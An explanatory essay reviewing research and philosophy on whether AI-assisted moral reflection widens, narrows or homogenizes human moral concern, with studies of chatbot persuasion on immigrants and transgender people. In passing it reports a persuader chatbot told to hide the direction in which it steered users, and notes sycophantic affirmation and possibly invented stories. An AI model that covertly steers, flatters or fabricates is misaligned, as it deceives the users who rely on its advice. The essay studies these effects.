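# Whether AI-assisted moral reflection widens or narrows human concern

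## What is an AI aid to moral reflection, and what would it mean for concern to widen?

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and can hold a conversation. An assistant, or chatbot, is a product built on one. People mostly use assistants for practical work, but they also bring them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, how much they owe a difficult parent, or whether it is wrong to eat meat. A *reflection aid* is any AI system that helps a person or group think through such a question by arguing, advising, asking questions or mediating.

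Some philosophers have proposed building such aids because people make moral choices with too little information and with biases they do not notice. Expectations differ about whether the aids would change whom people care about. A patient, well-informed aid might talk people out of exclusionary views, meaning views that give a group little or no moral weight because of what the group is. An aid that mostly agrees with its user could instead strengthen those views. And if millions of people consult the same few systems, their moral judgments might become more alike. All of these effects could occur at once, in different people or with different systems, which is part of why the evidence is hard to interpret.

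### Persuaders, advisers and mediators

Researchers have studied AI in three roles. One is the persuader, which aims from the start to move the user toward a particular view. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot was instructed to stay calm and respectful, to restate the other person's reasons before adding a new perspective, and never to reveal which way it was guiding that person's rating. To the user, this could feel much like help with thinking.

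An AI adviser answers a question the user brings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, describes conversations of roughly ten to more than two hundred exchanges in which the AI acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating, drug use, gaming and careers. Users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing, told the AI it was right, and often adopted its moral vocabulary as their own standard. But these questions are about how to live one's own life, and hardly any of them bear directly on whether foreigners or animals count morally.

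A mediator helps a group by summarizing what members have said, guiding their discussion or drafting a statement they might all accept. This may change the group's text without changing any member's private view.

The AI's role limits what an experiment can show. When a persuader shifts people's views, the experimenter chose the direction, so the result is evidence of how strongly the AI can influence people but little evidence of which way ordinary use would shift them. An adviser has no assigned direction, but it can still steer people, which means influencing what they conclude, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering can come from the user's one-sided account, from sycophancy (a model's tendency to affirm the user more than the case warrants) or from the model's moral leanings.

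In an October 2026 poll of 2,000 British adults, 21% of respondents and 42% of Generation Z used AI chatbots for personal guidance, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026). Neither figure isolates moral questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) lists ethics as a separate topic. The company sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of these requests, and ethics and four other topics made up the rest. Anthropic counted only questions about what the person should do in their own life, so the 6% excludes general questions such as whether fish have rights.

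*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) covers a broader category, "deep and meaningful conversation", with religion, morality, politics and music given as examples. In its December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults, 24.9% of those who used language models at least weekly used them for such conversation at least occasionally. Moral talk with AI is clearly not rare, but none of these figures measures how much of it concerns who deserves moral weight.

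### Proposals for artificial moral advisers

Philosophers were proposing AI moral advisers well before chatbots became common. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) sorts the designs into three types, using a classification by the philosophers Lara and Deckers. An *exhaustive* adviser reaches the moral verdict itself, and the person (or another machine) carries it out. An *auxiliary* adviser starts from the user's stated values and provides facts and recommendations that fit them. A *Socratic* adviser questions the user and comments on whether the answers are factually, conceptually, logically and ethically sound.

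These designs would treat an exclusionary view differently, though none was meant to widen concern. An exhaustive adviser's response would depend on whose interests its builders programmed it to count. An auxiliary adviser would work within the user's exclusions, so a person who states that foreigners' interests do not matter would get well-researched advice on that basis. A Socratic adviser could at least press the user to explain why nationality should matter. This does not guarantee a wider view, since a person can also become consistent by excluding more.

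Giubilini and colleagues object that all these designs rest on values that are fixed in advance or that the user can find by introspection, whereas people often learn what they value from what they do, and their values shift. They propose a personalized system, iSAGE, which would adapt a language model to one person's writings, conversations about dilemmas, questionnaire answers and possibly records of behavior. If the user asked for advice, iSAGE would describe how someone who has made the user's choices ranks the relevant values and what that person would therefore probably do. It would also give its reasons and degree of confidence, and the user could reject the description. In their example, Alex values family but has a new job that keeps her travelling. The system detects from her calendar that she is visiting home less often, and alerts her.

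Giubilini and colleagues call this a moral mirror and note that seeing a gap between one's ideals and conduct can motivate a change in either. This matters for breadth of concern because a person whose diet contradicts a professed concern for animals might change the diet or might decide that animals never mattered that much. Giubilini and colleagues also mention a risk that such a system makes its own predictions come true. A system trained on somebody's past seems more likely to reproduce that person's existing moral circle than to change it. To counter narrowness, they suggest that the user could also consult a second model based on an admired thinker, such as the philosopher Peter Singer. iSAGE is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a moral adviser.

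*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) raises a different worry, that an adviser that only issues recommendations may get people to act well while their own moral skills decay from disuse, a process known as moral deskilling. If the adviser is taken away, users return to their old conduct because they never understood the reasons for changing it. The paper distinguishes deferring to an authority from learning by inspiration. If one person points another to the window instead of telling them it is raining, the second person can look, and their knowledge no longer depends on the first. The paper therefore favors Socratic designs. Its argument also suggests that experiments in this area should test whether a change in concern survives once the AI is gone.

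Their standard for success doesn't settle whether concern widens, because it doesn't specify whose interests should count. They count something as moral enhancement if it strengthens people's motivation to do what they ought, which includes giving weight to other people's interests even when that requires some sacrifice. A man could become far more self-sacrificing toward his family and country without coming to care about anyone new. And if people come to care about outsiders mainly through sympathy, a questioner that grades their logic may be training the wrong ability. Giubilini and colleagues raise a version of this objection, saying that the emphasis on logical rigor could limit the role of emotion in moral reasoning.

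### The moral circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person counts for their own sake. The image comes from Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*, where a being is either inside the circle or outside it. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) rejects this division as too crude, since people can grant a being some standing without treating it as a priority. It separates breadth (how many kinds of beings get any concern) from depth (how much each kind gets). Here, *breadth of concern* covers both.

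People's behavior can differ from their moral attitudes. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two imaginary people. John thinks animals' interests do not matter, but he is vegan because he believes that tolerating cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to humans. Mary thinks animals' interests do matter but still eats them, because changing would take too much effort or because she has other priorities. Only Mary's circle includes animals if the circle is defined by attitudes, and only John's does if it is defined by conduct. Mary has the wider circle under the definition above, which is a little uncomfortable because John's behavior is presumably better for animals.

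In real people, too, attitudes are only loosely linked to conduct. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) compared two groups of unusually altruistic people with controls. People with broader moral concern were more supportive of helping strangers and distant others, but breadth of concern predicted behavior only in some cases. An AI could therefore change what people say about refugees without making them more likely to help.

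People also leave others out of the circle because they dehumanize them, which means seeing the members of a group as less than fully human, such as less able to suffer, to reason or to love their children. This is one of several reasons for exclusion. Crimston and colleagues cite research in which a being's perceived capacity to feel predicts how much moral standing people grant it, so people will tend to grant less standing to a group they think feels less. Excluding a group may also lead people to dehumanize it. Han and Graham, in *Going in, moral, circles*, suggest that a person who feels responsible only for those of the same ethnicity and nation may come to dehumanize immigrants as a result.

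But people can exclude others from their concern without dehumanizing them. Many people have little concern for murderers because of what murderers have done, though they don't doubt that murderers can feel pain. Others see foreigners as fully human but think a government or a family should look after its own. A reflection aid that makes an outgroup's inner life vivid could help when people dehumanize that group, but do nothing in cases like these.

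### How researchers measure breadth

The best-known measure of the breadth of moral concern is the Moral Expansiveness Scale of Crimston and colleagues. Respondents place each of 30 entities, including a family member, a refugee, a chimpanzee, a coral reef and a child molester, in one of four zones. The zones are the inner circle (3 points), for those whose welfare the respondent feels obliged to ensure, the outer circle (2), the fringes of concern (1) and outside the boundary (0). Totals can therefore range from 0 to 90. In a first sample of 117 Americans, the average total was 44.2. Family and friends scored highest, animals and the environment scored below all the human groups except villains, and villains scored lowest, below plants.

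People with very different patterns of concern can get the same total score. A person who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and excludes the other 15 scores 45, as does a person who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes and excludes none. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* also points out that the zones combine several ideas: what standing a being deserves, whether the respondent has an obligation to it, and whether the respondent feels personally responsible for it. Someone might well think that a child in a distant country deserves moral standing but not feel personally responsible for that child.

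The choice of entities also matters. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, cut the list to ten and dropped politically charged entries such as refugees, terrorists and national leaders. In their sample, economic conservatives scored lower on the full scale (a correlation of −0.25), but the link nearly disappeared on the short one (−0.08). Crimston and colleagues think the missing entries are the likely reason. If so, the finding that conservatives have narrower circles depends partly on which entities are listed. In the same study, scores on the full scale correlated at 0.24 with people's stated willingness to die to save others from a hypothetical dictator. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, and stated willingness is only indirect evidence of how people would act.

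Another design, used in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, had participants divide 100 "moral units" among 16 nested rings, from immediate family out to all things in existence. Unlike the Moral Expansiveness Scale, where a person can rate strangers higher without rating anyone else lower, this design fixes the total, so every unit for strangers comes from someone closer. It would therefore not detect an AI conversation that made a person care more about everyone equally. Han and Graham used the same 16 rings in a single question that asked students to name only the outermost ring they cared about. The answer shows where concern ends but not how it is distributed among the rings inside. The format also requires everyone's concern to spread outward in the same order, so someone who loves animals but despises foreigners cannot answer accurately.

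Experiments on prejudice and persuasion often use simpler measures:

- Feeling thermometers, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), are quick and easy to repeat. They record liking. It is possible to dislike a religious group and defend its rights without hesitation, or to feel great warmth toward cows and eat them.
- Policy items ask about admission of refugees, say, or farm animal welfare laws. Some set one priority against another: in one item that Crimston and colleagues used, respondents weighed giving America the world's best hospitals against ending slavery where it persists. Answers depend on factual beliefs too. A person who becomes convinced that a refugee program is well run may support it more while caring about refugees exactly as much as before.
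- Speciesism scales measure agreement with statements that give a being less moral weight because of its species. They get at the principle directly, but they say nothing about human outgroups, and people can reject the principle in a survey and ignore it in a supermarket.
- Real donations cost the giver something, which makes them harder to fake. The sums in experiments are usually small, though, and a gift can reflect a wish to look good, trust in a particular charity, or a reason like John's that has nothing to do with concern for the recipient.

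Agreement between several measures of concern would be more convincing than a large shift on any one. Few experiments with AI have used even one measure designed to capture breadth of concern, so most of what they imply about the moral circle is inferred from attitudes toward a single group or policy.

### Correction, reinforcement and homogenization

Reflection aids have three expected effects. *Correction* occurs when people with exclusionary views come to give the excluded group more weight. *Reinforcement* occurs when people come to hold their starting view more strongly or more extremely. *Homogenization* occurs when people's moral judgments become more alike. The numbers in the following example are invented. Five people give an outgroup a moral weight between 0 (none) and 1 (the same as their own group), and each then discusses it with an AI.

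| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Correction | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Homogenization | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Reinforcement | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Under correction, everyone below 0.5 moves halfway to 0.5 and the others don't change. Under homogenization, everyone moves halfway to 0.6, so Ana and Ben rise while Eve, the most inclusive of the five, drops from 0.9 to 0.75. Under reinforcement, each person's distance from 0.5 grows by half, but no one goes below 0 or above 1.

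A researcher who saw only the mean could not tell these apart. Correction and homogenization end at 0.56 and 0.55, a gap that no ordinary experiment would detect, so the researcher would report a modest widening of concern in both cases. Reinforcement leaves the mean at 0.50, which looks like no effect, even though Ana now gives the group no weight. The standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) reveals reinforcement, but it shrinks under both correction and homogenization. To separate those two, the researcher has to look at Dev and Eve. That takes answers from the same people before and after they talk to the AI, sorted by where they started, and a comparison group that did not talk to it, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway.

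Whether homogenization raises or lowers the mean also depends on where the common point lies. The mean rises in the homogenization row only because the common point is 0.6. If the five had moved halfway toward 0.3 instead, their answers would have been just as close together, but the mean would have fallen to 0.40.

A higher score doesn't always mean better judgment, either. To score the full 90 on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a person must feel as obliged to a terrorist and a rose bush as to their own child, which few people would consider wise. Crimston and colleagues give fetuses as an example of beings at the disputed margin, where people disagree about whether inclusion is overdue or a mistake. Concern can also grow but be misdirected. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* imagines Susan, who cares about animals but supports factory farming because she believes that existing is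 always better for them than not existing. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct moral answer against which to grade an AI's advice. The same applies to grading the people who take that advice. Most readers will see a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 in the weight someone gives to immigrants as progress, but they would disagree about the same rise for embryos or murderers.

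## Does reflection widen concern when no AI is involved?

To judge whether an AI aid widens concern, one needs to know what reflection does without it. Many philosophers have expected ordinary reflection to widen concern, because people who leave a group out often hold values that seem to count it in. The consistency argument runs like this:

1. A person gives moral weight to some beings for a reason, for example that they can suffer.
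2. Other beings, whom the person leaves out, can suffer too.
3. No further difference between the two groups justifies treating them differently.
4. A reason that holds in one case holds in every case that is alike in the relevant respects.
5. So the person must either count the excluded beings or stop treating suffering as the reason for counting anyone.

The argument so far is a matter of logic, and it leaves people with a choice. To predict that concern will actually widen, we must also assume that reflection makes people notice the mismatch and that those who notice it usually extend their concern to the others. Most of the dispute is about these two assumptions and step 3.

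### Singer's escalator

Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) starts from the practice of giving reasons. In his example, a member of a tribe takes nuts that others have gathered but lets nobody take hers. When the others ask why the cases differ, she needs a reason the whole group could accept, such as that the best warriors deserve a larger share, because "it benefits me" will not satisfy them. She must then accept a smaller share if her fighting skills decline, even if she gave the reason insincerely. Singer argues that people who have to justify themselves to a group gradually come to see their own interests as one set among many.

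The need to persuade other members explains fairness within a tribe, but the tribe does not need to persuade outsiders and may do very well by ignoring them. Singer raises this objection himself and answers that reasoning is like an escalator, which people may board for a short ride and then find hard to leave before the top. He argues that someone who rejects "because it is mine" as a justification within a society cannot use "because it is my society" as a justification when dealing with other societies. He extends this reasoning to every being that can feel pleasure or pain, but no further, because he thinks nothing we do can matter to a tree or a mountain.

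Some history is consistent with this. In 1790 France's revolutionary assembly abolished a law that barred foreigners from inheriting property, saying the law violated human brotherhood. The Napoleonic code soon limited the right to inherit to foreigners whose own countries gave French citizens the same right, and France dropped that limit in 1819. England did not give foreigners equal inheritance rights until 1870.

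The logic is less secure, because Singer concedes that "everyone should pursue their own interests" is a disinterested principle and does not contradict itself. The same must be true of "everyone should put their own nation first", which a patriot can consistently recommend to foreigners. Singer has a separate argument against such principles. If they only express a preference, it should count for no more than anybody else's. If they are supposed to be moral truths that hold regardless of anyone's interests, he finds it mysterious what such truths could be. But this argument depends on a substantive theory of ethics, and a person can be consistent without accepting it. Singer also writes in the preface to the 2011 edition that he has become more open to objective moral truth, which makes the second half of the argument harder to rely on.

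Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) also treats growing inclusion as a central kind of moral progress, but gives social conditions a much larger role. On their account, human moral psychology is flexible. People become exclusionary when outsiders seem to pose a threat through disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, while people in safer and richer societies are freer to examine their norms and extend them. Progress can therefore reverse, and propagandists can help reverse it by making a harmless group look dangerous. If Buchanan and Powell are right, the same reflection might widen concern in a secure population but have no effect in a frightened one, so findings from Californian undergraduates may not apply to people who feel less safe.

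### The coherent excluder

The main objection to the consistency argument is that reflection starts from what the person already believes. The best-known account of moral reflection is *reflective equilibrium*, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with considered judgments, which are moral judgments made confidently and under good conditions, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together.

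A man may be sure that hurting dogs is wrong and equally sure that eating bacon is not. The principle "it is wrong to make animals suffer for our pleasure" explains his first judgment but conflicts with the second. He could give up bacon, or he could narrow the principle to pets. If he is more confident about bacon than about the broad principle, the method allows him to narrow it, which leaves him with a coherent view that gives pigs no weight.

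The philosopher Sharon Street describes extreme cases of this possibility, which she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*. These are imaginary people whose values are bizarre or horrible but fit together perfectly. One is an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to maximize the suffering of others. He has made no mistake of fact or reasoning, so more reflection would only make him better at causing suffering. Street holds that a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, and she accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truth reply that he would still be wrong. But on both views he could reflect forever without changing his mind, so their disagreement makes little difference to whether reflection widens concern.

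Singer (2004) notes that thinkers in many times and places have found it obvious that we owe more to members of our own race or religion, though most contemporary ethicists do not find it obvious. If the strength of those intuitions did not justify them, he argues, the strength of our intuitions about fellow citizens does not justify those either. This gives people a good reason to distrust exclusions they find comfortable, but only if they already think the racial intuition was a mistake.

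People can also respond to the consistency argument by questioning the principle behind it. Singer's well-known principle that we must rescue a drowning child, even at some sacrifice to ourselves, seems to require most of us to give away a great deal to save distant children. Most people accept the duty to the drowning child but balk at the rest. An essay on Singer in The New York Review of Books raises the question of whether their reluctance shows that something is wrong with the principle, even if nobody can easily say what. Someone who reasons this way has noticed the mismatch and resolved it without caring any more about distant children.

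The usual reply is that hardly anyone is like Caligula. When people exclude a group from their concern, they often rely on factual claims, for instance that its members feel less pain, are less intelligent or commit more crime, and evidence can correct these claims. Singer quotes Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American racism, *An American Dilemma*, which describes how this might work. White Americans who held racist attitudes also professed values that applied to all human beings, and public discussion kept making them face the conflict. False beliefs had helped them explain it away, but these became harder to maintain as science and education spread.

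I find it hard to doubt that this explains some historical change, but the reply does not apply to a patriot who sees foreigners as fully human and still puts compatriots first. And in Myrdal's account, the false beliefs are partly rationalizations, which people hold because they support an exclusion they already favor. If one rationalization is refuted, people may just look for another.

### What happens when people study the argument

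*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, reports the best test of the consistency argument. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected a lesson on the ethics of meat to change what students bought, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. The three researchers divided 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat cannot justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. These students then discussed the article for 50 minutes and could watch an advocacy video at home. The other group did the same with an argument for giving to charity instead of buying luxuries.

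In a questionnaire sent about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group (d = 0.35, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations). The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Before the lesson, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, this fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The drop lasted at least several weeks. It seems to have come from many students cutting back a little, since the receipts showed only one clear convert to vegetarianism.

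The results are mixed. When students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, 10% of each group chose a meal without meat, though only a third of the vouchers were used. Students' opinions about factory farming were only weakly correlated with what they bought (−0.13), so it is unclear whether a change of moral view caused the change in purchases. Students who had read the argument against luxuries were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid luxuries (d = −0.25). They may have been reacting against the argument, or they may have realized how much they would have to give up.

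In the earlier study, all the assistants who taught the meat sessions were vegetarians, and students were assigned to groups only partly at random. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the lesson with 730 students, using assistants with a mix of diets. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the students' larger purchases, though receipts were available for only 113 of them. It held steady among 226 students who had not taken the courses. Half the students in the courses saw graphic footage from factory farms in class, which made no detectable difference to their opinions.

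The argument may have persuaded students, but other people's example probably influenced them too. Students whose teaching assistant admitted to eating meat changed their views, but ended up less critical of meat than students whose teaching assistant was openly vegetarian. At the end of each session, students could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did ranged from 5% to 79% across sessions. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce a pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected after the first experiment that social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while Cokelet and Singer gave reason a bigger role.

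These experiments show that a short encounter with a moral argument can change conduct toward animals, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence of where reflection leads when nobody is steering it. The assigned reading argued for one side, as an AI persuader does, so the instructors chose the direction of the change. The researchers also asked students only what they thought about eating factory-farmed meat, not how much weight they gave to animals' interests.

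### Appeals to eat less meat

Most attempts to change people's diets have smaller effects than the Riverside lessons. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, pooled 41 randomized trials of 112 interventions, with about 87,000 people in total. They included only trials that measured what people ate or bought at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. Appeals to health (0.08) and the environment (0.09) did slightly better than appeals to animal welfare (0.03), the only kind of the three that asks people to care about animals for the animals' sake.

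Even these figures may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Green and colleagues corrected for that, the average dropped to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they instead added 22 studies with weaker methods, the average rose to 0.2, which suggests that weaker methods explain much of the optimism in earlier reviews. In the comments on a forum summary, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, Green adds that 95 of the 112 results were not statistically significant, and that rigorous trials published by advocacy groups found a small backlash on average. He notes that many trials were too small to detect a modest effect, so some of these interventions probably work a little.

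The Riverside result is less of an outlier than it looks. Meat purchases in the first experiment fell by roughly 0.1 standard deviations, using a standard conversion, which is above the average in the meta-analysis but still small. A required reading followed by a peer discussion also demands more than a leaflet and is closer to what most people mean by reflection.

What people say right after an appeal can be a poor guide to what they do later. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, tested a 20-minute film about meat's harms to health, the environment and animals. In one experiment, people who had just watched the film were 242% more likely to say they intended to eat less meat than people who had watched an unrelated video. In another, the researchers waited 12 days and presented the follow-up as a separate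 study, so that participants would not feel pressure to give the expected answer. The film had reduced consumption of animal products by less than an ounce a week, an amount that could easily be chance. It also had not changed speciesism, one of the few direct measures of moral concern in the literature.

### Stories and arguments on the doorstep

Research on human outgroups has had somewhat better results, though with a method that relies less on argument. In *deep canvassing*, a canvasser tries to reduce a voter's prejudice through a non-judgmental conversation of about ten minutes, in which the two exchange personal stories.

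Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied such conversations about transgender people in Miami. They first recruited voters for a series of online surveys that appeared unrelated to canvassing. Canvassers then visited these voters at home and talked about either transgender people or, for comparison, recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with the lives of transgender people. This is similar to the consistency argument, but it appeals to a memory instead of a principle.

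Among the 501 people who came to the door, the conversation raised warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point feeling thermometer, compared with an 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months and also appeared among people who had started out less accepting than average, which is necessary for the change to count as correction. Support for a law against discrimination rose too, but only after the survey included a definition of "transgender". Watching an attack ad lowered support in both the canvassed and comparison groups, though the canvassed group remained more supportive.

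*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) then reported three larger experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, some canvassers exchanged stories with voters about immigrants they knew and about times when someone had shown them compassion. They also corrected common misconceptions and argued for more inclusive policies. Other canvassers offered only the corrections and arguments. The table gives the effects on an overall index of attitudes and includes the 2016 experiment for comparison.

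| Outgroup | What the canvassers used | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people (2016) | Personal stories, a video and arguments | 0.16 |
| Unauthorized immigrants | Personal stories and arguments | 0.08 |
| Unauthorized immigrants | Arguments and corrections only | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Transgender people | Personal stories, a video and arguments | 0.08 |
| Transgender people | Stories in a video, and arguments | 0.08 |
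| Transgender people | Personal stories and arguments, by phone | 0.04 |

These are averages for everyone who identified themselves to a canvasser, including people who ended the conversation early, so the effect on those who stayed was larger, at 0.12 for attitudes toward immigrants. The share of inclusive policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, and attitudes were still more favorable about four months later. An AI version of deep canvassing would have to be compared with these modest effects.

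The third row counts against the idea that evidence can correct exclusion. Canvassers addressed the misconceptions and gave the arguments without the stories, and attitudes barely changed. The test is not decisive, because voters may not have believed what a stranger told them, and these conversations lasted only about 5 minutes on average, compared with 11 for the full version. But Kalla and Broockman found no sign in a later experiment that longer conversations worked better.

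The stories may not have worked by exposing an inconsistency, either. In the second experiment, voters who only watched other people's stories on video changed as much as those who also told their own. Kalla and Broockman's later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), supports perspective-getting, their term for hearing about the experiences of someone in the outgroup. People may have to learn what someone else's life is like before they give it more weight, and they can't learn that by reflecting privately on their own principles.

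### Reasoning in defense of a settled view

Kalla and Broockman say plain argument fails because of its effect on people's self-image. Admitting an error and feeling manipulated are both unpleasant, so people look for objections. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population, for example, may answer that they still compete for jobs. Stories are harder to argue with. The canvassers also avoided criticizing anything the voter said, but they went on to explain why they disagreed, unlike a chatbot that might simply affirm the voter's views.

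A 1979 experiment shows how reasoning can protect a view. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, the same two studies on whether it deters murder. One study found that it did and the other that it did not. Each side rated the study that supported its view as better conducted, found faults in the other, and reported feeling more certain than before. The students were thinking about the evidence, and some of their criticisms may have been sound, but they looked much harder for flaws in the study that contradicted them.

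Training in moral philosophy does not seem to make people behave better. In earlier research that Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe, professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on many measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails and staying in touch with their mothers. Ethicists in 1930s Germany were no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party. Philosophers were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating it at about the same rate.

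Philosophy may change people early, in which case professors have already changed as much as they are going to. Schwitzgebel and colleagues mention this as one way to reconcile the ethicists' behavior with the students'. Another is that people mostly do what their peers do. A student who discovers that some classmates are giving up meat learns something new about what is normal, while an ethicist who reads another article on the subject still has the same colleagues.

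## Can conversations with an AI reduce exclusion?

Deep canvassing reduces prejudice a little, but it is slow. Organizations have to train canvassers, and each can talk to only one voter at a time. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, so matching even that small effect would matter. Several research teams have now tried to do this, focusing on different excluded groups. The strength of their evidence depends a lot on what they compared the chatbot with.

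### Immigrants

Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, came closest to repeating the doorstep experiments with an AI. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with a language model about either undocumented immigration or smartphones, in conversations with the same structure. This is a strength, because chatting with a machine for several minutes may change how people answer a survey whatever the topic, and both groups had done that.

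Right afterwards, the people who had talked about immigration were less prejudiced against undocumented immigrants than the comparison group (d = −0.12) and more supportive of pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14). An effect of 0.12 means the average person in the immigration group was less prejudiced than about 55% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. Human canvassers had roughly the same effect on voters who stayed to talk, though people who answer the door differ from people who sign up for a study. Five weeks after the AI conversations, during the 2024 US election, the immigration group's prejudice was still 2.56 points lower than the comparison group's on a 100-point scale.

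The researchers also coded the transcripts, with a language model's help, to find which parts of the conversation were associated with a change of mind. The best predictor of change in both prejudice and policy support was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's own experience with immigration, the participant acknowledged having none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information did not predict change.

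This fits the doorstep results, where stories also mattered more than arguments. But Kalla and Broockman decided at random who would hear stories, while here the sequence arose on its own in some conversations. People who readily admit that they know little about immigration may be easier to persuade by any method. A model also has no immigrant friends or relatives, so its stories are secondhand at best and may be invented. A participant who found out that the immigrant in a story never existed might well feel cheated.

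Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, tried to change which group people place immigrants in. They relied on the common ingroup identity model, which holds that people favor members of their own group and will therefore favor outsiders they come to see as fellow members. White Americans had five rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some received arguments that they and immigrants from Latin America share one American identity, and others that a person can be both Latin American and American. A third group had conversations that stressed differences, and a comparison group talked about technology in daily life. The analysis covered 658 people across these groups.

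Both inclusive conversations made people less likely to see the immigrants as a separate group (d = −0.32 for the shared identity and −0.29 for the dual one). They changed little else. Belief in the value of diversity rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, which could be chance. The conversations had no detectable effect on how many participants left an email address to get updates from three organizations that help immigrants (d = 0.05 and 0.06), but few people in any group did, so a small effect would have been hard to see. People in the shared-identity group were more willing to take actions such as petitioning (d = 0.24), but a test across all four groups found no reliable difference.

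Even the change in how people saw immigrants is less certain than it looks. Jeboda and colleagues excluded participants who could not say what the chatbot had mainly talked about, which removed 35% of the shared-identity group and 25% of the dual-identity group, but only 2% of the comparison group. The people who remained in the inclusive groups had therefore passed a harder attention check, and may have differed from the comparison group before the conversations began.

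Even when this approach works, it also widens the moral circle only up to a point, because it includes someone in a group people already care about without extending their concern beyond that group. A man who comes to care about his Guatemalan neighbor because she is an American too has no new reason to care about Guatemalans in Guatemala.

### Transgender people

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that used *moral matching*, fitting an argument to values the listener already holds. They drew on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Progressives tend to emphasize care and fairness, while conservatives often give priority to the other three. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about these concerns, and GPT-4o then used their answers in a conversation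 of about six exchanges on transgender rights. It might cite the American Medical Association to someone who valued authority, or tell someone who valued loyalty about families who had stood by a transgender relative, or about transgender veterans.

In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to have this conversation or none. Support for transgender people rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure and the statistical method. The table shows the estimates that adjust most fully for dropout and for how participants felt beforehand.

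| Measure | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Agreement with equal rights and protections | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Intention to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Index combining all three | 0.22 SD | 0.10 SD |

None of the figures in the last column differs reliably from zero. The estimate for intentions to act fell almost to zero, and the estimate for warmth fell by more than half. The estimate for equal rights did not shrink, but it became uncertain because fewer than half the participants came back.

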